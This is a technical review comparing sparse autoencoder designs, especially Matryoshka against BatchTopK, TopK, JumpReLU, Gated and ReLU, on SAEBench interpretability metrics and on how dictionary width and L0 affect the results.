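In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data made by summing 3,072 known directions. They then kept each decoder fixed and replaced the encoder with an iterative search, run separately on every input, that could change both the active latents and their values. Explained variance rose from 66% to 89% for the ReLU SAE and from 81% to 92% for the TopK SAE, narrowing the gap from 15 percentage points to about 3.5 at similar L0. Most of the ReLU SAE's disadvantage in this easy setting therefore came from its encoder.

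Yin and colleagues found support for this on real activations with a new design. They took trained ReLU SAEs, replaced the ReLU with a flexible curve shared by all latents, and trained the curve and the other weights for another 20 million tokens. The curve developed a jump near zero, much like JumpReLU's. For 4k SAEs on Pythia-160M with an L0 of about 40 or 80, the new curve closed around 80% of the error gap between ReLU and TopK. In a similar SAE with an L0 of 122, the error fell from 2.60 to 1.69. The same extra training with an ordinary ReLU reduced it only to 2.54, so the gain came almost entirely from the new curve.

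### Matryoshka's squared error and next-token loss

Matryoshka's lower ranking is an expected tradeoff for avoiding absorption. As a result, it does better than the other designs on several concept tests.

In December 2024, Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs' disadvantage in reconstruction depended on the measure. They trained one Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents on layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B, and compared each of its five prefixes with a separate BatchTopK SAE of the same width and about the same L0. BatchTopK had lower squared error, but at the largest widths the two designs had similar effects on next-token loss. Bussmann and colleagues' best explanation was that the Matryoshka SAE had learned more meaningful features, which better captured what the language model uses to make predictions.

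Squared error and next-token loss can disagree because squared error counts every direction equally, while the language model is more sensitive to some directions than others. For a small reconstruction error **e**, the change in the model's predictions is roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{e}^{\top} F\, \mathbf{e}$$

where the matrix *F* describes how strongly the predictions respond to each direction. Suppose that one unit of squared error costs 0.10 in loss along one direction and 0.01 along another. An SAE that leaves 0.5 units in each has a total error of 1.0 and adds 0.055 to the loss. An SAE that leaves 0.3 in the first and 1.2 in the second has a total error of 1.5 but adds only 0.042.

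The result suggests that more of the Matryoshka SAE's error fell in directions that matter little for prediction, but it doesn't show that its latents were more meaningful. Gao and colleagues had already found a similar pattern without a nested loss. At an L0 of 128 and equal squared error, TopK SAEs increased next-token loss less than SAEs with other activation functions did. An SAE could also preserve the directions that matter for prediction while mixing several concepts in each latent.

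The tie is weak evidence because it came from a single Matryoshka SAE. On SAEBench's larger set at layer 12, Matryoshka SAEs also scored lower than BatchTopK and TopK on loss recovered.

### Automated interpretability

Automated interpretability scores barely differ between the designs. In the December 2024 comparison, every SAE scored between 0.84 and 0.88. Each latent's score is the judge's accuracy on 14 text sequences, so the gap between the highest and lowest SAE is about half a sequence per latent. The early Matryoshka prefixes scored slightly higher than BatchTopK SAEs of the same size, and the later groups of latents scored slightly lower. Bussmann and colleagues suggested that later latents might be harder to describe because they are constrained by the earlier ones, but they also thought the differences could be noise.

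Human raters found little difference either. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had 12 people rate the interpretability of 342 latents from Gated and ReLU SAEs, mostly without knowing which was which. They scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26), and a test of whether they were more interpretable fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). All the raters were the paper's authors or their colleagues. In manual and automated studies, JumpReLU's designers also found its latents about as interpretable as those of Gated and TopK SAEs.

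One automated test did find a clear difference between TopK and ReLU latents. Gao and colleagues described each latent with short word patterns, sometimes with wildcards, and checked how well the patterns predicted when it fired. At the same width and similar L0, the patterns caught over 1.5 times as large a share of activations for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, with only slightly more false positives. They took this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations.

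Their test sampled activations at random, so it included many weak ones, where a ReLU latent is most likely to fire because of interference. SAEBench's judge is given only four activating sequences per latent, some chosen because the latent fires strongly, so it may miss this problem. Similar SAEBench scores therefore show that the designs' latents are about equally easy to describe, but don't reliably show whether the latents also fire when they shouldn't.

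### Improving reconstruction directly

Comparing designs can't show whether better reconstruction causes better latents, because designs differ in other ways too. A more direct test is to take a trained SAE, improve its reconstruction and see what happens to its other scores. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, did this by adding a short final stage to ordinary training. The new loss is

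$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big)$$

where KL measures how much the reconstruction changes the language model's predicted probabilities. At each step, α rescales the KL term to the same size as the squared error. This keeps the total loss on its usual scale, so existing settings for the sparsity penalty still work.

Using this loss for only the last 25 million training tokens removed 20–50% of the increase in next-token loss. It usually matched or beat end-to-end training, which uses both terms from the start and takes much more compute. The exception was a TopK SAE with an L0 of 20, where the short stage had not converged.

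Much of the error seems simple to correct. A very small, rank-2 adjustment to the SAE's weights gave more than half of the benefit. Small corrections placed after the SAE also helped, but added almost nothing once the SAE had been fine-tuned.

Karvonen then fine-tuned SAEs from the SAEBench suite for 15 million tokens and reran the benchmark. He also tested TopK SAEs trained end to end:

| Design and training | Higher scores | Lower scores |
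|---|---|---|
| ReLU, fine-tuned | sparse probing, RAVEL | SCR, TPP |
| TopK, fine-tuned | SCR, TPP | RAVEL, unlearning |
| TopK, end to end | none reported | RAVEL, absorption, SCR, TPP |

Fine-tuning improved next-token loss for both ReLU and TopK SAEs, but RAVEL, SCR and TPP scores moved in opposite directions. The changes were substantial for ReLU and smaller and less consistent for TopK. Karvonen suggests that ReLU SAEs had more room to improve because they start with worse reconstruction and suffer from shrinkage.

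The effect varied even within one design. In a separate experiment with TopK SAEs trained from scratch on unshuffled text, the same kind of fine-tuning slightly lowered SCR and TPP.

The end-to-end SAEs are the clearest evidence against using next-token loss as a stand-in for the other metrics. They matched the fine-tuned SAEs on loss but scored notably lower on four concept tests. Karvonen suspected that this was partly because the training text was unshuffled, since computing the KL term requires whole passages and neighbouring tokens resemble each other. Larger batches should reduce the effect of this similarity, but increasing the batch from 2 passages to 32 during fine-tuning made little difference to the scores. He did not repeat the check for full end-to-end training.

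He also raises the possibility that end-to-end SAEs score lower on SAEBench because they represent the language model's computation more faithfully, and that computation is more entangled than the concepts the benchmark tests. Even if that is right, a lower next-token loss does not reliably show that an SAE has separated the concepts people want to find.

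## Results on absorption, concept detection and disentanglement

Matryoshka SAEs rank fifth of SAEBench's seven designs on loss recovered, but they come first on most of the tests that use labelled concepts. Karvonen and colleagues base their main comparison on the 65k SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, where the designs differ most, and the results here are for those SAEs unless noted otherwise. Their paper shows most scores only as curves against L0, so the order of the designs is clearer than the size of the gaps:

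| Metric | Best at L0 40–200 | Worst | Matryoshka's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Matryoshka | ReLU | 30–40% |
| Sparse probing, one latent | Matryoshka, or close to it | none stands out | small |
| SCR | Matryoshka | ReLU | 30–40% |
| TPP | Matryoshka | ReLU | considerable |
| RAVEL | Matryoshka | ReLU | curves only |
| Unlearning | none named | none named | none reported |

### What "5 of 8" counts

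The usual summary of SAEBench is that Matryoshka SAEs perform best on five of its eight metrics. In the paper, those five are absorption, sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. The other three are unlearning, loss recovered and automated interpretability. BatchTopK leads on loss recovered. On automated interpretability, Bussmann and colleagues found Matryoshka SAEs comparable to BatchTopK and better than many of the other designs.

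Matryoshka's win on sparse probing is doubtful. In a heading of their March 2025 update, Karvonen and colleagues repeat that Matryoshka SAEs win on "5 out of 8" metrics, but in the text below it they list only four wins and describe Matryoshka as "near best" on sparse probing. Counted strictly, Matryoshka therefore wins on four of eight. Both counts apply only to the usual sparsity range. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka SAEs are often no better than the others.

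Other designs beat ReLU SAEs on 5 of 8 metrics: loss recovered, absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. This result is separate from the "5 of 8" discussed above.

### Absorption

The clearest gap between a Matryoshka SAE and its BatchTopK control is on absorption. At an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for Matryoshka and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The BatchTopK SAE also needed three latents per first letter on average, while the Matryoshka SAE needed one. Since the test counts all three as main latents, splitting alone doesn't explain BatchTopK's absorption rate of 0.49.

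The December 2024 comparison, which used layer 8 instead of layer 12, found a similar ratio between Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs but lower absorption rates. Matryoshka SAEs stayed at about 0.03 at every width, while the larger BatchTopK SAEs reached about 0.29. The rates may differ between the two comparisons because the later SAEs were nearly twice as wide and came from another layer, and because SAEBench revised its absorption metric around the same time. SAEBench's software also reports more than one absorption metric. In their study of hedging, Chanin and colleagues list a separate "absorption fraction" for cases in which the main latent still fires, but too weakly. Absorption rates from different papers therefore do not always measure the same quantity.

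Karvonen and colleagues report that hierarchical designs, of which Matryoshka is the only one in the suite, lead by 30–40% on absorption and SCR. They don't specify the L0 or which design they compared against, and the figure is hard to reconcile with the absorption gap at an L0 of 40. The absorption rates there are 0.05 for Matryoshka and 0.49 for BatchTopK, which become scores of 0.95 and 0.51 on SAEBench's inverted scale, a lead of 86%. The lead would be smaller if Matryoshka were compared with the best flat design instead of BatchTopK, or if the results were averaged over higher L0 values, where absorption is lower.

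ReLU SAEs absorb the most. Among the designs in between, p-annealing consistently absorbs less than Gated, although Gated reconstructs better. The two-latent calculation for "elephant" suggests that p-annealing should encourage more absorption, because absorption reduces the penalty on that token from 2λ to 1.07λ with p-annealing's final exponent of 0.2, but only to 1.41λ with an ordinary L1 penalty. Karvonen and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Dead latents may be responsible, since they probably produced the misleading result for ReLU SAEs in the beta. The calculation is also very simple. It shows that absorption lowers the penalty but gives little indication of how much absorption training will produce.

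### Detecting a concept with one latent

Sparse probing separates the designs poorly. With one latent per concept, they score within a narrow range, well above the 0.65 baseline from probing a single dimension of the residual stream. Chanin ran this test with five random seeds on a Gemma Scope SAE of the same width and from the same layer, and accuracy averaged 0.722. Chanin calculated that two SAEs scored once each must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, which is about half of this SAE's gain over the baseline.

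Within the band, Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs scored best at low L0 and beat BatchTopK at every L0 they tested. But ReLU SAEs scored highest overall, at an L0 above 200, which is outside the range most researchers use. This is the only metric in the suite on which ReLU, the oldest design, comes first.

A design that absorbs heavily may still do well because the test averages each latent over up to 128 tokens before training the probe. Suppose a latent for French fires with value 1 on every French token and never on English ones. If other latents absorb 40% of its cases, its average on French documents falls from 1 to 0.6, which still separates them perfectly from English documents, where the average is 0. Absorption would affect the result only if it stopped the latent from firing on nearly all of a document's tokens. Averaging may also help the denser ReLU SAEs, because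 false activations caused by interference add a similar amount to the averages for texts with and without the concept.

Some of the noise in the scores seems to come from how the test chooses a latent. In the December 2024 comparison, Bussmann and colleagues expected a Matryoshka SAE's score to rise steadily as they used larger prefixes, because each prefix contains all the latents of the smaller ones. It didn't, and they suspected that the test was not picking the best available latent. A larger dictionary offers more chances to pick a latent that scores well on the training texts but worse on new ones.

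Karvonen and colleagues also tested principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the directions along which the activations vary most. The SAEs' advantage over PCA grows substantially when the probe can use five latents instead of one, though the differences between the SAEs do not become clearer.

### Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation

Matryoshka SAEs perform best on both ablation tests, by a margin Bussmann and colleagues call significant, and ReLU SAEs perform worst. In the December 2024 comparison, Matryoshka SAEs also beat BatchTopK SAEs on TPP at nearly every width and number of ablated latents.

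Karvonen and colleagues report that the relative differences between designs stay consistent from 5 to 50 ablated latents but not at 500. This is a minor limitation, because nobody would inspect 500 latents by hand. A more serious limitation is that Chanin later audited both metrics and judged them too unreliable for evaluating SAEs.

Karvonen and colleagues had already found one odd result on TPP. They trained TopK SAEs with 16k latents on two versions of the language model Pythia-1B, one fully trained and one with its initial random weights. SAEs from the trained model scored much higher on sparse probing and SCR, as expected, since a random network has no learned concepts to find. On TPP, however, SAEs from the random model scored higher. They reasonably warn that the two TPP scores are not comparable, because probes on a random network start from a lower accuracy. But this doesn't explain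 why the random model's SAEs scored higher. A probe that starts at 84% has less accuracy to lose than one that starts at 94%, which should make a high TPP score harder to get.

SCR and TPP should measure the same thing, but in the reweighting experiment by Chanin and colleagues, the best SCR scores came with heavier weights on the smaller Matryoshka prefixes than the best TPP scores did. This may be because the tests target concepts of different breadth, though nobody seems to have tested that explanation. SCR removes gender or the sentiment of a review, both of which appear in a very large share of texts. TPP targets narrower concepts, such as dentist and accountant among professions, or musical instruments among product categories. Heavier weights on the small prefixes protect the broadest concepts most, so they would help SCR more.

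### RAVEL and unlearning

RAVEL tests whether an SAE can change one fact about a city or a person without changing others. Matryoshka SAEs score highest for L0 values between 40 and 200, and ReLU SAEs again score lowest. Scoring noise affects this lead less than the leads on SCR and TPP. In Chanin's repeated runs, a difference of only 0.004 between two single scores was enough to be reliable.

Only the combined score is that precise. The cause score, which measures how often the intended attribute changes, varied much more between runs, so two SAEs must differ by 0.075 on it before the difference is meaningful. RAVEL's final score is the average of cause and isolation, and it hardly moved, so isolation must have fallen by almost the same amount whenever cause rose. Each training run apparently produces a learned mask that balances the two differently. A paper that reports only the cause score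 could therefore show a difference between two SAEs that are equally good overall.

RAVEL depends more directly on reconstruction accuracy than SCR and TPP do, because those two metrics add the SAE's reconstruction error back. Karvonen and colleagues leave the error out of RAVEL because including it often lowered the score by about 0.02. The language model then runs on the reconstruction alone, which puts an inaccurate SAE at a disadvantage.

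This may partly explain why ReLU ranks last, since fine-tuning ReLU SAEs for lower next-token loss also raised their RAVEL scores. It can't explain Matryoshka's lead, because Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct slightly worse than the BatchTopK SAEs they beat.

Unlearning shows no similar pattern. Karvonen and colleagues describe ReLU SAEs as comparable to the other designs and don't list the metric among Matryoshka's wins. The test may be too easy to reveal differences. Intervening strongly on a few latents can succeed even if many others carry the same knowledge, and a design needs to do well at only one of the 16 settings.

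Unlearning also depends heavily on the layer. For the Gemma Scope SAEs, scores were close to zero at the latest layer tested in each language model, whatever the width, and better at earlier layers. A null result at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, on a single set of questions, is weak evidence that the designs remove knowledge equally well.

### Telling the flat designs apart

Researchers proposed TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs mainly because they improved reconstruction. The four still differ on loss recovered at low L0, but they perform mostly alike on the other metrics. Karvonen and colleagues write in their update that these designs and p-annealing are often difficult to tell apart on SAEBench.

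Scoring noise would hide a small difference between designs. In Chanin's audit, the Gemma Scope SAE had an average SCR score of 0.174 with 10 ablated latents, and the smallest reliable difference was 0.031. A lead of 30–40% on such a score is 0.05 to 0.07, which is large enough to be reliable, but a lead of 10% is 0.017, which could easily be chance. For TPP with 50 latents, the average was 0.094 and the smallest reliable difference was 0.083, so one design would have to score almost twice as high as another for a single pair of results to show a reliable difference. Karvonen and colleagues compare whole curves, with several SAEs per design. This makes a consistent lead such as Matryoshka's more believable than a lead in any one pair of scores, but it doesn't help distinguish designs whose curves lie close together.

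There is also little reason to expect large differences among TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs. All four use versions of the same threshold rule, and all four reward using one latent where two would otherwise be active. A better threshold doesn't make the "elephant" latent any less likely to fire in place of the "starts with E" latent.

The benchmark's concept tests therefore give no strong reason to prefer any one of these four. Reconstruction, training compute and how easily each reaches a chosen L0 are better grounds for choosing between them. ReLU is the exception, since it trails on four of the six metrics in this group.

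### Why nesting helps

The best evidence that the nested loss causes Matryoshka's lead is the comparison with its BatchTopK control. Bussmann and colleagues found further evidence by testing variants that put less weight on the smaller prefixes or used three prefixes instead of five. Both changes make the loss more like that of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, and both moved the absorption and SCR scores closer to that SAE's scores.

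Less absorption can improve SCR by concentrating a signal in fewer latents. Suppose one latent for female words in a flat SAE carries 40% of the gender signal in a set of biographies, and 60 latents for particular words, such as "she", "Mary" and "alumna", carry 1% each. Zeroing the 20 most important latents removes 40% + 19% = 59% of the signal, and the biased classifier can still use the remaining 41%. If one general latent carries the whole signal, as nesting encourages, zeroing that latent removes all of it.

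The flat SAE's "alumna" latent also carries information about education, which helps to distinguish professors from nurses, so zeroing it to remove gender damages the signal that the classifier should keep. The same problem lowers TPP scores when two professions share a latent, and RAVEL scores when changing a city's country also changes its language.

In this example, zeroing 61 latents would remove the entire gender signal from the flat SAE too. This fits with the finding that the differences between designs no longer hold at 500 latents, although scores at that setting are hard to trust for other reasons.

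Nesting should help most with broad concepts, because the smallest prefix has to represent them. SAEBench's labelled concepts are mostly broad, such as gender, sentiment, the language of a document and common professions. Large labelled datasets exist for these concepts because they are common. A benchmark of rare, specific concepts would depend more on the later latents, which contribute to fewer of the nested reconstruction losses, so Matryoshka's lead might be smaller.

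The usual argument for nesting also depends on a narrow SAE representing parent features perfectly. According to a comment under Karvonen and colleagues' SAEBench announcement, this assumption seems to be wrong, and the work on hedging supports the comment. The benchmark results suggest that, on these tests and at this width, hedging does less harm than the absorption it replaces.

### How far first letters can stand for absorption

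All of SAEBench's evidence on absorption comes from one task, in which the general concepts are the 26 possible first letters of a token and the specific concepts are the tokens themselves. The task has also become standard for new designs. Both *AbsTopK* (2025), which allows latents to take negative values, and *Tree SAE* (2026), which builds a hierarchy into the dictionary, use it to measure absorption.

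The first-letter task is practical because anyone can label a token's first letter without error, and each token has only one, so the hierarchy is certain. Few other concepts are this clear-cut. Whether a word refers to an animal can depend on the sentence, and a word such as "Detroit" belongs to several general concepts at once.

In an appendix to *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the sparsity loss whenever one feature implies another and the more specific feature sometimes occurs. The sparsity loss therefore favors absorption for "Detroit" and "city in the USA" as well as for spelling examples such as "elephant" and "starts with E".

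The proof gives the direction of the pressure but not the amount of absorption, which could differ a great deal between kinds of concept. An SAE can absorb "starts with E" into "elephant" only if it has an "elephant" latent, and a 65k dictionary has room for latents for thousands of common words. First letters may therefore show more absorption than concepts whose specific cases are too rare to get their own latents. The test also counts every token in its vocabulary list once, however often it occurs in real text. Since an SAE is more likely to have latents for frequent words, the rate in running text could be higher than the reported rate.

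Other failures can also look like absorption. SAEBench always treats the latent that best predicts a letter as a main latent, even if it predicts the letter badly. If an SAE has no real latent for words starting with Q, its "main" latent contributes little and other latents supply most of the letter direction, so the absorption score is high even though there was no Q latent to absorb. *Tree SAE* guards against this by requiring an F1 score above 0.4 for a latent to count as representing a letter. Absorption can also be overcounted when a letter latent's pre-activation is positive but below the threshold. The latent does not activate, and any small contributions from other latents count as absorption.

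These problems matter more for the absolute rates than for the comparison between Matryoshka and BatchTopK. Nesting should prevent both losing a general latent to splitting and having holes in it, and either failure makes the concept harder to detect. But the problems make it risky to read 0.49 as the share of cases that any general latent in a BatchTopK SAE would miss. Less is also known about the noise in this metric, because Chanin left it out of the audit on the grounds that it diagnoses one failure and doesn't measure overall quality.

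In their hedging study, Chanin and colleagues built a probing dataset from parts of speech, including determiners, personal pronouns and plural nouns, because these are very general concepts that SAEBench's probing tasks don't cover. The probe reads the activation at the last token of each word instead of averaging over a document, so a latent that fails to fire where it should affects the result directly. SAEs with moderately reduced prefix weights did better on these sparse probing tests than SAEs with the standard weights, even though the standard weights protect more strongly against absorption. Reducing absorption as far as possible is therefore not the best policy, even on tasks where absorption should hurt most.

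Bussmann and colleagues made two measurements that cover the whole dictionary and need no labelled concepts. One takes the highest cosine similarity between each latent's decoder column and any other column, then averages these values across latents. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the "elephant" example, a clean pair of latents has a similarity of 0, while the absorbed pair has 0.71 because the "elephant" column points halfway between the two features. Matryoshka SAEs had a substantially lower average than the other designs.

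The other measurement used a second, smaller SAE trained on the decoder columns. This "meta-SAE" had a quarter as many latents as the original SAE and described each column with about four of its own. A meta-SAE can reconstruct the columns well if many of them are mixtures of the same few directions. At the largest width, meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in BatchTopK's columns and 42% in Matryoshka's.

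Both results show that Matryoshka latents overlap less with each other across the dictionary, so the advantage isn't confined to first letters. They can't show how much of the difference is due to absorption, because latents for "red triangle" and "red square" overlap even without it. They are also fairly insensitive to hedging. A parent latent that contains 0.2 of its child's direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 with a clean latent for the child, compared with 0.71 under absorption. An SAE that replaces absorption with hedging will therefore look better on this measure even if many of its latents remain slightly mixed.

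## How dictionary width and sparsity change the results

Matryoshka leads on the concept tests among SAEs with 65k latents and an L0 between 40 and 200. Researchers choose the width and L0 before training, and on several metrics these choices matter as much as the SAE's design.

### From 4k to 65k latents

Karvonen and colleagues found that loss recovered and automated interpretability generally rose in every design as width increased from 4k to 65k latents. Absorption got worse in all of them, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. SCR with a fixed number of ablated latents fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka.

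Bussmann and colleagues report much the same when they average over L0 values of 40, 80 and 160, though this isn't independent confirmation because they used SAEBench's SAEs as baselines. They also found that as BatchTopK dictionaries got wider, meta-SAEs explained more of their decoder columns, which means the latents shared more structure. The amount explained stayed roughly constant for Matryoshka dictionaries.

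Karvonen and colleagues say in a heading that only Matryoshka improves on disentanglement with scale, but their appendix shows that ReLU SAEs also improve on SCR between 16k and 65k latents. This doesn't make ReLU a good choice, because it has the lowest SCR scores of any design. But the improvement is hard to reconcile with any explanation based on absorption, since ReLU SAEs absorb the most.

A later set of SAEs casts more doubt on the claim. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, used SAEBench's training code and tests on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, but took their training text from a collection of web pages called FineWeb instead of The Pile. These are their scores for SAEs trained on 500 million tokens, with the change from 16k to 65k latents (higher is better throughout):

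| Design | L0 | Absorption score | SCR | TPP | RAVEL | Automated interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 80 | 0.907 → 0.750 | 0.354 → 0.261 | 0.039 → 0.019 | 0.573 → 0.584 | 0.821 → 0.831 |
| BatchTopK | 160 | 0.975 → 0.923 | 0.328 → 0.202 | 0.087 → 0.060 | 0.619 → 0.619 | 0.800 → 0.792 |
| JumpReLU | 83 | 0.865 → 0.729 | 0.325 → 0.255 | 0.045 → 0.022 | 0.572 → 0.582 | 0.822 → 0.813 |
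| JumpReLU | 167 | 0.952 → 0.872 | 0.325 → 0.231 | 0.108 → 0.053 | 0.604 → 0.630 | 0.775 → 0.755 |
| Matryoshka | 80 | 0.993 → 0.980 | 0.459 → 0.433 | 0.130 → 0.091 | 0.560 → 0.607 | 0.849 → 0.820 |
| Matryoshka | 160 | 0.978 → 0.986 | 0.442 → 0.352 | 0.204 → 0.151 | 0.610 → 0.624 | 0.827 → 0.817 |

SCR falls with width in every row, including Matryoshka's. It also falls for ReLU SAEs, from 0.273 at 16k (L0 of 163) to 0.146 and 0.182 at 65k (L0 of 107 and 220, respectively). Each comparison uses only one SAE per width, so chance in training could explain some of the changes. Matryoshka's drop of 0.026 at an L0 of 80 is also within the scoring noise that Chanin measured for SCR, but its drop of 0.090 at an L0 of 160 is well outside it. The different training text may be why these results disagree with SAEBench's.

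In both sets of results, Matryoshka's lead grows with width. In the table, its SCR lead over BatchTopK rises from 30% to 66% at an L0 of 80, and from 35% to 74% at an L0 of 160, because BatchTopK's score falls more than Matryoshka's. This fits a warning in the March 2025 update by Karvonen and colleagues that Matryoshka's advantages may shrink or disappear in smaller dictionaries.

Automated interpretability rises in only one of the six rows, so width doesn't reliably improve it either.

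### Why SCR falls in wider dictionaries

Karvonen and colleagues favour feature splitting as the explanation, since a wider dictionary spreads a general concept over more latents unless a nested loss prevents it.

They also consider a simpler explanation, that 20 latents are a smaller share of a wider dictionary (0.12% at 16k and 0.03% at 65k). At an L0 of 80, the average latent fires on 0.49% of tokens in the narrower SAE and 0.12% in the wider one. Ablating 20 average latents therefore removes a quarter as much activity from the wider SAE.

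To test this, they measured SCR with 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500 ablated latents and compared the two widths at each setting. Designs other than Matryoshka and ReLU still tended to do worse at 65k. They conclude that the size of the intervention doesn't explain the decline, and that splitting or absorption probably does.

This test is weaker than it looks because, at every setting, it still ablates a smaller share of the wider dictionary. Matching the shares would mean comparing, for example, 5 ablated latents at 16k with 20 at 65k. If splitting were the cause, we would also expect much the same result as under the simpler explanation, since ablating four times as many latents should remove a concept that is spread over four times as many. Neither explanation accounts for a deficit that remains however many latents are ablated. The most likely cause of such a deficit is that the latents carrying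 the unwanted concept also carry the wanted one, as the "alumna" latent carries both gender and education.

The beta results suggest that spreading accounts for much of the decline. Narrow TopK SAEs clearly outperformed wide ones when few latents were ablated and L0 was low. When Karvonen and colleagues took the best score across ablations of 10, 50, 100 and 500 latents, they reported only that wide SAEs had no clear advantage.

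RAVEL provides another check because its learned mask can copy as many latents as necessary. In the results from Ghosh and colleagues, RAVEL scores rise or stay level with width in every row, while SCR and TPP fall. This pattern would make sense if wide SAEs keep attributes separate but use more latents for each. Better reconstruction may also raise RAVEL scores. Width seems to be more of a drawback for someone who has to pick a few latents by hand than for someone with enough labelled data to train a mask.

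Apart from any effect on splitting, Matryoshka SAEs may scale better because their smallest prefix grows with the dictionary. In the standard recipe, this prefix is 1/32 of the dictionary, or 128 latents in a 4k SAE, 512 in a 16k SAE and 2,048 in a 65k SAE. Hedging is much worse in very narrow dictionaries, so a larger prefix should reduce hedging in the latents that represent the broadest concepts. Training all three widths with a smallest prefix of 2,048 would show how much of the improvement comes from the larger prefix.

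### A million latents, and longer training

Karvonen and colleagues extended the comparison to much wider dictionaries by testing the Gemma Scope SAEs at four widths, from 16k to about a million latents, on three layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Loss recovered and automated interpretability improved consistently with width, while absorption, SCR and TPP got worse, so the decline in flat SAEs continues well beyond 65k latents.

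These are all JumpReLU SAEs trained without a nested loss, so they can't show whether Matryoshka SAEs would still perform well at a million latents. Gemma Scope 2 could help answer that. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features*, its Matryoshka-trained SAEs come in widths of 16k and 262k latents, with three sparsity settings.

Ghosh and colleagues found that wide flat SAEs fell further behind narrow ones on SCR as training data increased from 5 million to 500 million tokens. This suggests that the wide SAEs' poor scores in SAEBench were not due to its fixed budget of 500 million training tokens being too small for them. At an L0 of 80, the 16k BatchTopK SAE led the 65k one by 0.022 after 5 million tokens and by 0.093 after 500 million. For JumpReLU, the gap grew from almost nothing to 0.070.

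Over the same range, the 65k BatchTopK SAE's absorption score fell from 0.899 to 0.750, probably because more training lets a wide dictionary learn more of the specific latents that absorb general ones. The 65k Matryoshka SAE improved on both metrics, from 0.399 to 0.433 on SCR and from 0.925 to 0.980 on absorption. Too little training doesn't seem to be why wide flat SAEs score poorly, though training on billions of tokens might still change the results.

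### Which metrics favour which L0

The metrics disagree even more about sparsity. The 16k ReLU SAEs from Ghosh and colleagues cover a wide range of L0 values, from 84 to 1,290:

| L0 | Loss recovered | Absorption score | RAVEL | TPP | SCR | Sparse probing | Automated interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 0.964 | 0.726 | 0.484 | 0.010 | 0.207 | 0.806 | 0.849 |
| 163 | 0.977 | 0.746 | 0.521 | 0.017 | 0.273 | 0.800 | 0.802 |
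| 271 | 0.984 | 0.791 | 0.554 | 0.021 | 0.283 | 0.796 | 0.785 |
| 564 | 0.990 | 0.890 | 0.594 | 0.027 | 0.277 | 0.805 | 0.749 |
| 1,290 | 0.995 | 0.947 | 0.641 | 0.030 | 0.268 | 0.805 | 0.712 |

Karvonen and colleagues describe a similar pattern across designs. Low L0 often improves automated interpretability. High L0 improves loss recovered, RAVEL and TPP, and reduces absorption. Moderate L0 is best for SCR and sometimes for sparse probing, though sparse probing is flat here.

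Latents become harder to describe as L0 rises, probably because each one fires on more tokens. In the densest SAE in the table, the average latent fires on about 8% of tokens, which is a lot for one short description to cover.

TPP and RAVEL scores are highest at L0 values above 400, which surprised Karvonen and colleagues because most researchers stay below 200. They suggest that a very sparse SAE has to combine several concepts in each active latent, which makes the concepts harder to separate. SCR scores don't follow this pattern, although SCR tests nearly the same thing as TPP, and the team has no explanation for the difference.

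No L0 is best for everything, so they recommend 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise. Below that range, absorption is severe and TPP is poor, while above it the latents become harder to interpret. For general use, they suggest a large Matryoshka SAE with an L0 in this range. The exact value still matters. In the 65k Matryoshka SAEs from Ghosh and colleagues, increasing L0 from 80 to 160 raised TPP from 0.091 to 0.151 but lowered SCR from 0.433 to 0.352.

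### Where the rankings change

L0 also affects which design scores best, since Matryoshka's lead on the concept tests often disappears above an L0 of 200. One reason is that flat SAEs absorb less at higher L0 values, so nesting has less absorption to fix. Among the 65k SAEs from Ghosh and colleagues, Matryoshka's lead over BatchTopK on the absorption score shrinks from 0.230 at an L0 of 80 to 0.063 at 160. Its lead on SCR shrinks much less, from 0.172 to 0.150, so lower absorption can't be the only reason Matryoshka does better on SCR.

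Matryoshka SAEs can also do badly at very low L0 values. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, attributes this mostly to dead latents rather than to a basic flaw in the design.

### The case for a correct L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, roughly the average number of features present on a token, rather than being only a tradeoff between benefits. If L0 is too far from this value, the SAE learns directions that mix features.

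A small example shows why a low L0 causes mixing. Suppose two features, each of strength 1 and at right angles, each appear alone on 20% of tokens and together on another 40%. An average of 1.2 features are present per token, but the SAE can use only one latent. With one clean latent for each feature, it reconstructs the single features perfectly but misses one feature whenever both are present, for an average squared error of 0.40. If the second latent instead points halfway between the two features, the SAE reconstructs the pair exactly and has an error of 0.5 only when the second feature appears alone. The average error is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so training favours the mixed latent.

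Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the effect of L0 on artificial data with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50 features. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, but the SAE's squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an SAE that used the true feature directions at the same L0. An L0 of 18 also caused mixing, but many latents were still correct.

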